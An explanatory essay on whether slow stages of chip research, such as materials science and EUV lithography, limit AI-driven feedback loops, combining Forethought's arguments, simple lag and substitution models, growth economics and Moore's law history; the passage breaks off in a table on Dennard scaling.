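# Do slow stages of chip research, such as materials science and EUV machines, limit AI progress?

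## The stages of chip research and the claim about slow ones

Training a modern AI system takes an enormous number of calculations, which developers run on many thousands of specialised computer chips at once. They need more chips to run the finished system for its users. Better chips let a developer train a more capable system, or run the same one for less money and electricity. Companies and institutes in several countries share the research into better chips. Some look for new materials or design the machines that chip factories use, while others develop manufacturing methods or design the chips themselves.

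AI may come to do much of this research. Better AI would then improve chips, and better chips would improve AI, in a feedback loop. People disagree about how fast this loop could run, partly because some of the work is slow. New materials and new lithography machines (which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon) have taken ten years or more to reach factories. If every improvement has to wait for such work, even AI systems that think very quickly would get better chips slowly.

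Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill deny that the loop has to wait for the slow stages. They make their case in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), published by Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the impact of advanced AI. The argument takes up only a few lines of an appendix, but it is important to the paper because the main text treats chip research as something that can feed back into AI within months.

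### From the laboratory to the data centre

A new material for transistor channels, now on its way to the factory, illustrates the stages of chip research. A transistor is an electrical switch, and a large AI chip contains many billions of them. Current flows through a narrow strip called the channel, and a voltage on an electrode beside it, the gate, turns the current on and off. Today's channels are made of silicon. Engineers would like them shorter and thinner, but imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* explains that in a very thin silicon channel the charge carriers lose mobility and the current drops sharply. (imec is a Belgian institute where chipmakers and machine builders develop future manufacturing methods together.) Crystals called 2D materials, such as molybdenum disulphide, might solve this problem. Their single layers are only about 0.7 nanometres thick, and carriers should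 stay fairly mobile in them however thin the channel gets.

Finding such a compound and learning how it behaves is materials research. For 2D materials, that work began years ago, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel shows 300 mm fab compatible integration of 2D transistor contacts* places the main difficulty at a later stage, in manufacturing. Modern factories process silicon discs, or wafers, that are 300 millimetres across. The new channels have to survive that processing undamaged, using only steps that a factory can repeat reliably. An announcement on the trade site Design & Reuse describes working transistors of both electrical types on such wafers, with 50 nanometres from one gate to the next. Products are still far off. According to eeNews Europe's *Imec adds 2D semiconductor channels to logic scaling roadmap*, imec plans for 2D materials to come after a chip generation due in about 2035.

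A factory also needs machines that can handle the material. Equipment research produces the tools that deposit films, etch them, measure them and print patterns on them. For 2D materials, engineers have not yet settled even whether to deposit the film on the wafer at high temperature or use a cooler method. The most important company for printing is ASML, a Dutch firm whose most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) points out that no other company makes such machines. Before a chipmaker can use an advance made at ASML, ASML and its suppliers must build a new machine and the chipmaker must fit it into a factory.

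Process development turns materials and machines into a recipe for making working chips by the million. The leading company is TSMC of Taiwan, which did 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to Stanford University. The recipe for the newest transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides, can have more than 2,000 tightly interdependent steps, according to *Accelerating Chipmaking Innovation for the Energy-Efficient AI Era* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article sponsored by the equipment maker Applied Materials. Engineers make test wafers, measure them, change the steps and start again. The result is a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as "5nm" (the name no longer matches any measured size), together with a set of rules on what a chip designer may draw.

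Within those rules, a chip design company arranges the transistors into a processor. Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, leaves the manufacturing to others. A factory, or fab, then prints the design on wafers. Stanford University describes design as primarily an intellectual task and fabrication as primarily a physical one, and this difference affects how soon AI could take over each. Finally, technicians install the chips in data centres, where cooling them can be difficult. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 processors share a rack that gives off 120 kilowatts of heat, far more than cold air can carry away.

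The lag of a stage is the time from a research result to its use in chips that run AI. Published figures cover different parts of that time. Applied Materials says a new concept takes 10 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to a commercial fab, according to Electronic Design's *Applied Materials to Build $4 Billion Lab Focused on New Process Tech* (2023), and IEEE Spectrum gives the same range. In imec's *20 year roadmap tearing down walls*, the institute's Luc Van den hove put the time from the first EUV machine to high-volume manufacturing at about ten years. He put it at only three years for EUV's successor, High-NA EUV, which prints finer features because of its larger numerical aperture (roughly, a wider cone of light).

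The lead time for process development has to be estimated from two sources. Applied Materials' *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center* describes work on technology three to four generations ahead of production. imec's *Smaller better faster* describes plans for a new generation every two to two and a half years. Multiplying the two figures suggests that development starts roughly six to ten years before production.

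| Stage | Present-day lag | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials research | 10 to 15 years | New concept in the laboratory to commercial use in a fab | Electronic Design; IEEE Spectrum |
| Equipment research | About 10 years for EUV; 3 years planned for High-NA EUV | First machine to high-volume manufacturing, leaving out the research before the first machine | imec |
| Process development | Roughly 6 to 10 years | Distance between current development work and production, calculated from the number of generations | Applied Materials; imec |
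| Integration into a fab | Months | Bringing finished technology into an existing factory | Forethought |
| Chip design | Over 2 years of development; often no wait afterwards | Developing a chip; then finished design to start of printing | Stanford University; Forethought |
| Printing | Many months | Producing a stock of new chips | Forethought |
| Installation | No separate figure | Forethought's list of lags ends with printing | Forethought |

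The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some years twice. The 10 to 15 years for a new material already include the time equipment makers and chipmakers take to learn to use it. The two years for chip design differ because they measure how long the work takes, so a faster team would shorten them directly. The figures are also rough. Applied Materials sells machines and is promoting a research centre of about $5 billion that it says will shorten these delays, so it has a reason to make the old way look slow. Forethought's "months" are the authors' own round estimates.

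Improvements can arrive often even when each takes a long time to develop. imec's plan has a new node every two to two and a half years, even though each node draws on work that began much earlier, because several generations are in development at the same time. The ten years for a material are the delay before a discovery made today can help anyone build better AI, not the time between advances.

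### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other programs, and the main lag is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips, and the lag is the years it takes to build a new factory. They use the term "intelligence explosion" for very fast AI progress driven by such loops.

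The chip technology loop matters most if software alone does not get far. Forethought gives the software loop about an even chance of producing accelerating progress by itself and the chip technology loop about 65 per cent, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Those odds depend on the returns to research, meaning how many times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. They do not account for lags, which Forethought treats as a separate constraint, so a loop with excellent returns could still take years to complete.

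Forecasters disagree about how long this process will take. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes one camp that expects software to drive a burst of progress lasting 3 to 12 months, with chips and robots becoming the main drivers later. Another camp expects little from software and thinks chip hardware and robotic workers will accelerate progress over 5 to 20 years. The second camp therefore sees slow chip research as a problem from the start, while the first sees it as a problem for after the software burst, when AI may already be very capable.

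### The argument of the appendix

The appendix to the Forethought paper, "Are there really just three feedback loops?", concedes that the three-way division is somewhat arbitrary. Each loop contains quicker and slower parts. Within chip technology, a new design can often go straight to printing, whereas ASML's improvements have to wait for machines, and basic materials science feeds into chips with lags that are sometimes very long. The authors then give their reasons for thinking that a loop need not move at the pace of its slowest part. In numbered form:

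1. People will automate the stages with the shortest lags first, and these will generate more and more AI progress.
2. As AI progresses, innovation will shorten the longer lags.
3. In many cases the slower stages are only a small part of what drives progress.

The authors conclude from these claims that the slowest stage does not set the overall speed. The claim about the order of automation depends on the claim about shrinking lags, since early automation helps with the slow stages only if the resulting AI can speed them up. The claim that slow stages contribute little does not depend on the other two. If it is true, a stage could stay slow for decades without reducing the overall speed much.

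The order in which the stages would be automated is the easiest part of the claim to defend. Forethought expects anyone who wants fast AI progress to start with software, where results come soonest, and then move to work that requires no refitting of factories, such as Nvidia's chip design. Automating chip research could also be delayed because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice, the tasks vary widely, and hardware experiments must be done physically, where checking a result takes longer than running a program. These obstacles are greater in a materials laboratory or an optics workshop than for a design team working on computers, so the slow stages would probably also be late to benefit from AI.

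The claim that AI will then shorten the long lags is more important to the argument but has less support. The appendix does not estimate how much shorter they would become. Elsewhere the authors give the example of new techniques for building chip factories more quickly, and they sketch three scenarios that differ in how soon AI shortens the lags. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months, and the resulting AI cuts the lags in chip technology and chip production before software gains run out. In the "bumpy" scenario, software stalls after improving by a factor of about a thousand, and the chip loops start somewhat slowly. In the "gradual" scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate AI progress, and the lags at first keep it at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace. The authors find all three fairly plausible. They accept that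 long lags can slow progress, but they think sufficiently good AI would soon shorten them. They leave open how good the AI needs to be and whether software improvements alone can make it that good.

The authors think that basic materials science drives less chip progress than either Nvidia-style design work or the research at ASML, but the appendix gives no figures for this. The comparison places ASML among the larger drivers, although the same appendix has just used the company as an example of slow turnaround. The reply that slow stages matter little therefore applies to basic materials science but not to EUV machines. For those, the authors have only their other reply, that AI will shorten the lag. If it does not, then by their own account a large source of chip progress will still have to wait for slow machines.

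On the online forum LessWrong, where the authors also posted *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a reader noted that the paper gives the chip technology loop a lag of months. The reader asked whether improvements at ASML would take longer, since they often require new fabs, and the reply from the authors' side was "Agreed!" This concession matters because the paper defines chip technology as better chips without more factories, and a new fab takes several years to build, according to Stanford University. Where ASML's advances need new fabs, that part of the chip technology loop has the lag that the paper assigns to chip production. Since the reader said "often" rather than "always", some machines may go into existing fabs, which would shorten the wait, though ASML would still have to build the machines first.

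### The case that the slowest stage sets the pace

The opposing view starts from the fact that a chip has to pass through every stage, and if one is missing, a company has nothing to sell. Economists call components complements when they must improve together, so that a slow one holds back the rest, and substitutes when gains in one can make up for delays in another. If the stages of chip research are complements, speeding up the fast ones soon stops helping. A thousand tireless chip designers, for example, would explore everything the current process node allows and then need a new one, which they could not have until process engineers, machine builders and materials researchers finished their work.

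An article in IEEE Spectrum gives technical support for this. It says that the choice of materials shapes how manufacturers combine the process steps, which determines the design rules, which in turn govern how power reaches the transistors. Heat from the wiring then limits how tightly engineers can pack the chips. Likewise, in a finished system, more efficient processors help little if memory cannot supply data fast enough, and faster memory helps little if the package cannot bring the two close together. The article adds that the industry's old method, in which each group finished its work and handed it on, suited a time when engineers could improve steps separately. If the article is right, the stages now depend on each other more than they used to, and the past would be a poor guide to what can be gained by speeding up only one.

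Forethought's own estimate of the room for improvement also gives some support to the opposing view. Forethought thinks chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred) within the current paradigm, and by about six in all if it came near a physical limit on how little energy computation can use. The other four orders of magnitude would presumably require new kinds of device, and quite possibly new materials. Basic materials science could therefore be a precondition for most of the remaining improvement, even if it has contributed little so far.

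This exposes a gap in the claim that slow stages contribute little. Each stage made its past contribution while all the other stages were also advancing, so we can't infer from its share of past progress what would happen if it stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that materials research had supplied a tenth of past gains. If the stages are substitutes, freezing it would reduce future progress by about a tenth. If they are complements, the loss might start at a tenth and grow as the other stages exhausted the improvements that existing materials allow.

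Even the size of the past share is uncertain, since it depends on what counts as materials research. Applied Materials, in a press release carried by I-Connect007, credits its new chipmaking systems, which introduce new materials steps, with a significant portion of the gain in energy efficiency from one node to the next. The company is describing products it sells, and its claim concerns applied engineering, whereas the appendix discusses basic science, so both statements could be true. Whether materials are a small driver therefore depends on whether a new film in a new transistor counts as basic science or applied engineering.

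The opposing view also has weak points. "The slowest stage sets the pace" confuses the wait for a given discovery with the rate at which discoveries arrive. The steady arrival of new nodes shows that an industry can have a long wait and a fast rate at once, although in a feedback loop the wait does affect the rate, by an amount that has to be calculated. The lags are not fixed, either. Applied Materials hoped in 2023 to cut the time from laboratory to fab by up to 30 per cent, and by 2026 it was advertising a path potentially twice as fast, in both cases mainly by having chipmakers and equipment engineers work side by side. Halving a lag of 10 to 15 years would leave 5 to 7.5 years. These are a vendor's hopes and have not yet shown up in products, but they suggest that part of the delay comes from how companies organise the work. Finally, the dependence that IEEE Spectrum describes is between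 neighbouring steps at the leading edge, which does not rule out useful gains at an older node while a newer one is late.

The disagreement depends on several factual questions. How much does a ten-year lag slow a loop whose other parts take months? Which kinds of work made transistors better over the past six decades, and did the same kinds make AI chips faster once companies began designing chips specially for AI? How much of the improvement came from new materials, and would the rest have continued without them? When a machine or material has come late, have chipmakers stopped improving chips or found another way to improve them? Of the years that EUV and new materials took to reach the factory, how many were spent on thinking, which AI could speed up a great deal, and how many on running experiments and building machines?

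## How a time lag changes the rate of growth

A constant lag, however long, delays progress without changing its rate. Suppose a laboratory starts a ten-year materials project every January. It gets nothing for the first ten years, but then one project finishes every year, with ten under way at any moment. If each project took twenty years, the laboratory would wait longer for its first result and have to pay for twenty projects at once, but one project would still finish every year. New process nodes arrive steadily for the same reason.

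This reasoning works as long as the number of new projects does not depend on the results of old ones. In a feedback loop, the number does depend on earlier results, because better chips allow AI to do more research. If a result comes ten years late, its contribution to later research is also ten years late, and the same delay occurs in every round.

### A lag inside a feedback loop

The simplest equation for such a loop uses one quantity, x, for both the level of chip technology and the amount of research that AI can do with those chips. Research improves chips after a lag of τ years:

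dx/dt = k · x(t − τ)

The left side is the speed at which chips are improving now. The right side is the research capacity that existed τ years ago, multiplied by k, a constant for how much each unit of research yields. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies a more general form of this equation and calls the lag the loop's "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

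After a settling-in period, x grows exponentially at some rate λ. Substituting x = e^(λt) into the equation and cancelling gives

λ = k · e^(−λτ)

Because λ appears on both sides, a computer has to find it by trial and error. The table gives the answers for k = 1 per year. Without a lag, the loop would then multiply x by about 2.7 every year.

| Lag τ (years) | Growth rate λ (per year) | Time for x to double |
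|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 8 months |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.2 years |
| 5 | 0.27 | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 0.17 | 4.0 years |
| 15 | 0.13 | 5.2 years |

A reader can check a row with a calculator. For example, with a lag of five years, the unrounded λ is 0.265, so λτ is about 1.33 and e^(−1.33) is about 0.265, which matches λ. The value of k is illustrative, since nobody has measured it for a chip industry run by AI.

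The lag matters here, unlike in the laboratory with its yearly project. A 15-year lag cuts the growth rate to less than a seventh of what it would be with no lag. The loop still doubles almost three times in 15 years, because research from earlier years keeps arriving. Each extra year of lag slows growth less than the one before. The first year cuts the growth rate by 43 per cent, while increasing the lag from 5 years to 15 halves it.

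A lag also reduces the benefit of having more or better researchers. Suppose AI makes research ten times as productive, so that k rises from 1 to 10. Growth would be ten times as fast without a lag, but with a ten-year lag the growth rate λ only roughly doubles, from 0.17 to 0.34. For a stage with a long lag, the number of AI researchers may therefore matter less than whether they can shorten the lag.

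The equation above is a special case of the Euler–Lotka equation, which demographers have long used to calculate population growth from survival and from the ages at which people have children. The special case gives the growth rate of a population whose members start having children at age τ, have k children a year from then on, and never die. If two populations have the same number of children per person, the one that has them younger grows faster. Similarly, if two kinds of research yield equal improvements, the one with the shorter lag adds more to the loop's growth rate.

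### Increasing returns do not cancel the lag

The equation assumes that the returns to research are exactly one, meaning that doubling cumulative research doubles chip technology. The real figure could plausibly be higher. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research has recently given about five doublings of computing per dollar. They cut this to about three when they count only human thinking, raise it because better chips also allow more capable AI, and lower it again because chips are approaching physical limits. They end with a figure "comfortably above 1". However, the adjustments are large, and they call the work a rough research note.

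With returns above one, growth speeds up over time. In a model without lags it speeds up so much that x reaches infinity at a definite date. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but such models suggest that progress could become extremely fast within a short time.

Ord shows that a fixed lag prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, however high the returns are. Suppose each round of the loop adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, successive rounds give 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is explosive by ordinary standards, but each number is finite and the rounds never get shorter. Reaching 1,806 takes forty years if each round lasts ten years, and four years if each round lasts one.

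Growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI doing the research that doubles computer speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Ord doubts that real lags can shrink towards zero in this way, since some minimum time probably has to pass before any improvement is ready. In that case, growth would accelerate while the lags were shrinking and become a fast exponential once they reached their minimum.

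This result holds for a loop with a single lag, but AI research contains many loops at once. In Ord's examples, designing a successor to EUV lithography takes decades, finding better ways to train a model takes months, and improving the software around a finished model takes seconds. If the quick loops could run on their own, the slow ones would not matter much. Ord thinks the quickest loops would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed, because each covers only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research.

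### Two stages with different lags

In a model with two stages, the growth rate depends heavily on how the stages combine. Suppose a fast stage, such as chip design, has a lag of half a year, and a slow stage, such as materials research, has a lag of ten years. Both have k = 0.5, so they would contribute equally if there were no lags.

Suppose first that their gains simply add up. The growth rate then satisfies

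λ = 0.5 · e^(−0.5λ) + 0.5 · e^(−10λ)

and comes to about 0.414, a doubling every 1.7 years. With the slow stage removed altogether, it is 0.408. The slow stage thus supplies less than 2 per cent of the growth, because the materials now arriving come from research done ten years ago, when the loop's research capacity was about 63 times smaller. On these assumptions Forethought is right that the loop need not move at the pace of its slowest stage.

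The ten-year lag still cuts growth by about two-fifths, from the 0.70 it would be if the slow stage also had a lag of only half a year. The loop grows faster than the slow stage's pace, but almost entirely without that stage's contribution. The size of the loss depends on how large that contribution would have been, which Forethought thinks is small for basic materials science.

If chips improve only when both stages improve, x equals the level of whichever stage is behind, and the growth rate satisfies λ = 0.5 · e^(−10λ). This gives about 0.133, or a doubling every 5.2 years. The fast stage pulls ahead until its level is about 3.5 times that of the slow stage. After that it grows no faster than the slow stage, because materials research is holding back the chips that run the AI researchers working on chip design. Shortening the fast stage's six-month lag, even to six minutes, would not change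 the growth rate.

Both calculations use the same stages, lags and values of k, and differ only in whether gains in one stage can replace gains in the other. That difference makes one loop grow three times as fast as the other. How much slow stages limit AI progress therefore depends mainly on whether the stages are substitutes or complements.

### Between substitutes and complements

Real stages are unlikely to be perfect substitutes or perfect complements. The oldest formula for the cases in between comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a calculation that several processors can share. If a fraction p of a job runs s times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job runs

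1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Speeding up nine-tenths of a job a hundredfold makes the whole job about nine times faster, and even an infinite speed-up of that part would give only ten.

Amdahl's law applies directly to the length of a single research project. If AI can do six years of a ten-year project a hundred times faster, the project still takes slightly more than four years. In the one-stage loop with k = 1, this would raise the growth rate from 0.17 to 0.30. The law does not determine how many projects finish each year, because that also depends on how many a company runs at once.

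Economists use a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For two equally important components, A and B, it is

Y = (½ · A^ρ + ½ · B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the overall result, and the elasticity σ measures how easily one component can replace the other. The components are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose A is chip design and B is materials, both starting at 1, and AI makes designs a hundred times better while materials stay the same.

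| Elasticity σ | Relation between the components | Overall improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Perfect substitutes | 50.5 times |
| 2 | Substitutes | 30 times |
| 1 | Their levels multiply | 10 times |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.98 times |
| 0.3 | Stronger complements | 1.35 times |
| 0 | Perfect complements | None |

At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job whose two halves take equal time. Increasing A from 100 to infinity would raise the overall improvement only from 1.98 to 2. At σ = 1 there is no such limit, and every hundredfold gain in design multiplies the overall improvement by ten.

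Software and chips probably combine as in the case of σ = 1, since a program that needs half as many calculations and a chip that does twice as many per second together give a fourfold gain. Davidson and colleagues treat the loops roughly this way when they add the returns of software, chip technology and chip production to judge whether progress will accelerate. The stages within chip technology may fit together less easily, since designers depend on what the process node can print.

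σ is hard to estimate from a history of steady progress. If design and materials both double, Y doubles whatever the value of σ. If design alone improves by 1 per cent, Y improves by about half a per cent in every row of the table except the last. The rows diverge only when one component gets far ahead of the other, so σ is easier to estimate from cases in which a component came late and any progress had to come from the others in the meantime.

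### Weak links in the wider economy

Economists who study growth call components with σ below 1 "weak links". The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer about production in which every task has to succeed. Economists often illustrate it with the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. In 2011, Charles Jones of Stanford University extended the idea to help explain why some countries remain much poorer than others. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a more recent example from Jones, that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that, for example, a computer can invert a matrix extremely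 quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. In their model, AI gradually takes over tasks that people used to do. The tasks that remain can hold back growth for a long time, but growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build on that model and try to put numbers on it. They set σ at 0.3 and ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy. Output would rise by a factor of

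(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. If machines became infinitely productive at thinking work, which Jones and Tonetti put at roughly a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. These results depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution. In the case of thinking work, output would rise by 50 per cent if σ were 0.5 and would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

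Their simulations also show how much the last few tasks matter. In one version, 3 per cent of tasks can never be automated, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve at those tasks. In another, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. If automation continues at its historical pace, the two versions look almost the same for the next 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the explosion comes in about 2060. In these models of the whole economy, ideas improve machines and machines help to produce ideas, a feedback loop much like the one in chips.

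Jones and Tonetti base their choice of σ on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They also note that the share of US business income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent since 2000, although computing power has grown enormously. One would expect the share to fall like this if computers and other inputs are complements. But neither kind of evidence measures how far chip design can replace materials research. Their paper is also a preliminary draft, and its history of automation relies on estimates from ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".

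In their model, the tasks are complements, but within each task a machine can fully replace a worker. Chip research could be similar. Chipmakers may need smaller transistors or faster memory but have several ways to get them, only some of which require new materials. A stage that looks like a weak link would then be one of several possible routes. The elasticity between two stages depends on how many such routes exist, and engineers may find new ones once the old route becomes too slow.

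*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI developers' high ones to the two groups' different views on weak links. Some economists side with the developers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve each other's tools, while the extra output pays for more research. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not prevent such growth if automation advances fast enough.

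The condition about fast automation is important, but data on it are scarce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept the theoretical result but write that researchers lack data on which tasks will resist automation and how much those tasks would hold back progress. They also know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as long training runs, would limit the speed of AI research. Their article concentrates on software partly because hardware improvements typically depend on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles. Tom Davidson is an author of this article, the growth model and the Forethought papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

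### Linked components and unbalanced progress

Two other lines of research look more closely at how a lagging part holds back a technology. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a paper that the journal PNAS published in 2011, built a simple model of a technology with many components. An inventor picks a component at random and changes it, which also changes the cost of the components linked to it. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of that group falls. If each change affects d components, counting the one the inventor picked, then after many attempts, t, the cost of the whole technology falls in proportion to

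t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The links make a great difference. With γ = 1 and independent components (d = 1), a 10,000-fold increase in the number of attempts eventually cuts the cost about 10,000-fold. If every change affects four components, the same increase cuts it only tenfold. The total number of components has no effect on this long-run rate.

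When some components have more links than others, the slowest-improving component sets the long-run rate for the whole technology. The total cost is just the sum of the component costs, but as the others become cheap, that component makes up nearly all of what remains. Progress also becomes uneven, with long periods of little change and then a sudden large drop in cost when someone improves that component. If the steps in chipmaking now depend on each other more than they used to, as claimed in the IEEE Spectrum article, this model implies slower progress for the same number of attempts.

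Two features of the model limit how well it applies to AI. It measures progress per attempt, so an AI system that made a hundred times as many attempts a year would still speed up progress, if it could also make them on the slow component. The model also assumes an inventor who tries changes at random and never alters which components are linked. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better, and that engineers often improve a technology by rearranging its parts. They suggest cutting links between components to speed up progress.

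In *Bottlenecks* (2023), Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson looked for the same effect in economic data. They start from the idea that an industry can innovate only when several of its suppliers improve together. A carmaker with excellent software and sensors still cannot build a good electric car if batteries lag behind, so progress in software and sensors turns batteries into a bottleneck. They tested this on 462 US manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007, comparing each industry's productivity growth with its suppliers' average growth and with how unevenly that growth was spread among them.

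Industries grew more slowly when their suppliers' productivity rose at uneven rates. Doubling the variance of suppliers' productivity growth was associated with growth about 0.9 percentage points a year lower. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if this variance had stayed at its 1977–1987 level. They also found that industries patent less when they draw on fields that advance unevenly. Among these studies, this is the best statistical evidence that inputs are complements, because it comes from actual industries whose suppliers advanced at different speeds.

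The link between uneven suppliers and slow growth is still a correlation, although the researchers tried to rule out other explanations by using innovation outside the United States as an independent source of variation. *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* objects that the analysis does not address the main turning points in US productivity since the Second World War: the slowdown after the early 1970s, the recovery in the mid-1990s and the slowdown of the mid-2000s. This criticism mostly affects the claim to have explained the national slowdown, and the link itself could still hold. The study is also hard to apply to chips because it compares suppliers of many different goods over decades and does not measure how the stages of a single technology depend on each other.

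If the theory is right, fixing a bottleneck should also bring a large reward. The three economists predict that overall productivity should take off quickly once the lagging industries catch up, though they call this prediction "perhaps even rash" (quoted in Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*). In chip research, strong complements would therefore make a slow stage more harmful while it stayed slow, and would make speeding it up more valuable. An AI developer held back by slow materials research would have good reason to move its researchers from chip design to materials.

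### The research already under way

The growth rates for the loops with lags apply once growth has become steady. Growth would be different in the first years after AI speeds up research, because results from earlier research would still be arriving. Suppose a new process node comes every two years and each takes ten years to develop, so that five are under way at any time. Suppose also that AI starts to do most chip research in 2030 but cannot speed up work that has already begun. Those five nodes then arrive on their original dates, from 2032 to 2040, and nodes from research that AI started arrive only after that.

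This lets fast growth continue for a while, even if the stages are strong complements. The slow stage keeps advancing after 2030, giving the fast stages a new node to work with every two years. If each node doubles what materials and machines can do, the five nodes together bring a 32-fold improvement by 2040.

The buffer of old research is finite, however, and it arrives at the old pace. In the CES example with σ = 0.5, even infinitely good chip design could only double what the materials and machines allow. Chips in 2040 would be at most 64 times better than in 2030, compared with 32 times if design had just kept up with the nodes. A design team that used up the possibilities of each node in two months would have little left to improve for the next twenty-two. With σ = 1 or higher, design could keep improving chips between nodes, and the old research would add further gains as it arrived.

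## What made transistors better from 1965 onwards

The two-stage examples assumed that fast and slow research contribute equally. We have to estimate their real shares from the history of chips. The longest record concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on the most complex chips doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published it in April 1965. Moore (1995) recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that a trade magazine had asked him for a ten-year forecast. His data began with a single transistor in 1959 and reached circuits of 50 to 60 components by 1965, so the number had roughly doubled every year. He extended that trend to 1975 and forecast 65,000 components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, a figure quoted in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*.

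### Moore's own accounting

Ten years later the forecast had turned out about right, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, asked where the growth had come from. Sixteen annual doublings between 1959 and 1975 make an increase of about 65,000 times, which Moore split into three factors:

- The largest chips had about 20 times the area.
- Finer lines and spaces let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area.
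- Advances in circuits and devices, which Moore later named "cleverness", supplied the rest.

The first two factors multiply to 640, which leaves a factor of about 100 (65,000 divided by 640) for cleverness, the largest of the three. Because the factors multiply, they are most fairly compared by doublings. Of the sixteen doublings, larger chips gave 4.3 (27 per cent), finer dimensions gave 5 (31 per cent) and cleverness gave 6.7 (42 per cent).

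These factors do not match the stages of chip research exactly. Finer lines came mostly from lithography and process development. Chips could grow because factories made fewer defects, partly thanks to new equipment that projected the pattern onto the wafer instead of pressing a mask against it. Cleverness included better ways of isolating neighbouring components, which freed unused space. These required new manufacturing steps, so the 42 per cent did not come from chip design alone.

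In 1975 Moore thought that the gains from cleverness were nearly exhausted. The newest memory chips had almost no unused space left, and better packing could add at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. But growth slowed immediately. In 1995 Moore found that it had closely followed the product of the two remaining factors. That product had grown 640-fold in sixteen years, which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

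After gains from cleverness ran out, line widths kept shrinking at the old rate and chip area grew only slightly more slowly than before. This is consistent with the three factors multiplying (σ = 1). If they had been strong complements, the loss of cleverness should have slowed the other two considerably. However, the factors multiply partly by definition, since the number of components on a chip is its area times its density. Cleverness was also the factor closest to design, so we can't tell from this episode how well designers would have done if lithography had stopped improving.

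Moore gave one small example of a design that had to wait for equipment. In the early days of Fairchild Semiconductor, his colleague Jean Hoerni thought of the planar transistor, the type on which practical integrated circuits depend. It needed four precisely aligned mask layers, but Fairchild's camera for making masks had only three lenses, so no one tried the idea for a couple of years.

### Why smaller transistors were also faster

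More components would have been much less useful if they had run slowly or overheated. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues showed how to avoid both problems. They divided all the dimensions of an ordinary transistor, including the thickness of its insulating layer, by a factor κ. They also divided the voltage by κ and multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The other changes follow from these three. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical κ for one generation.

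| Quantity | Multiply by | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
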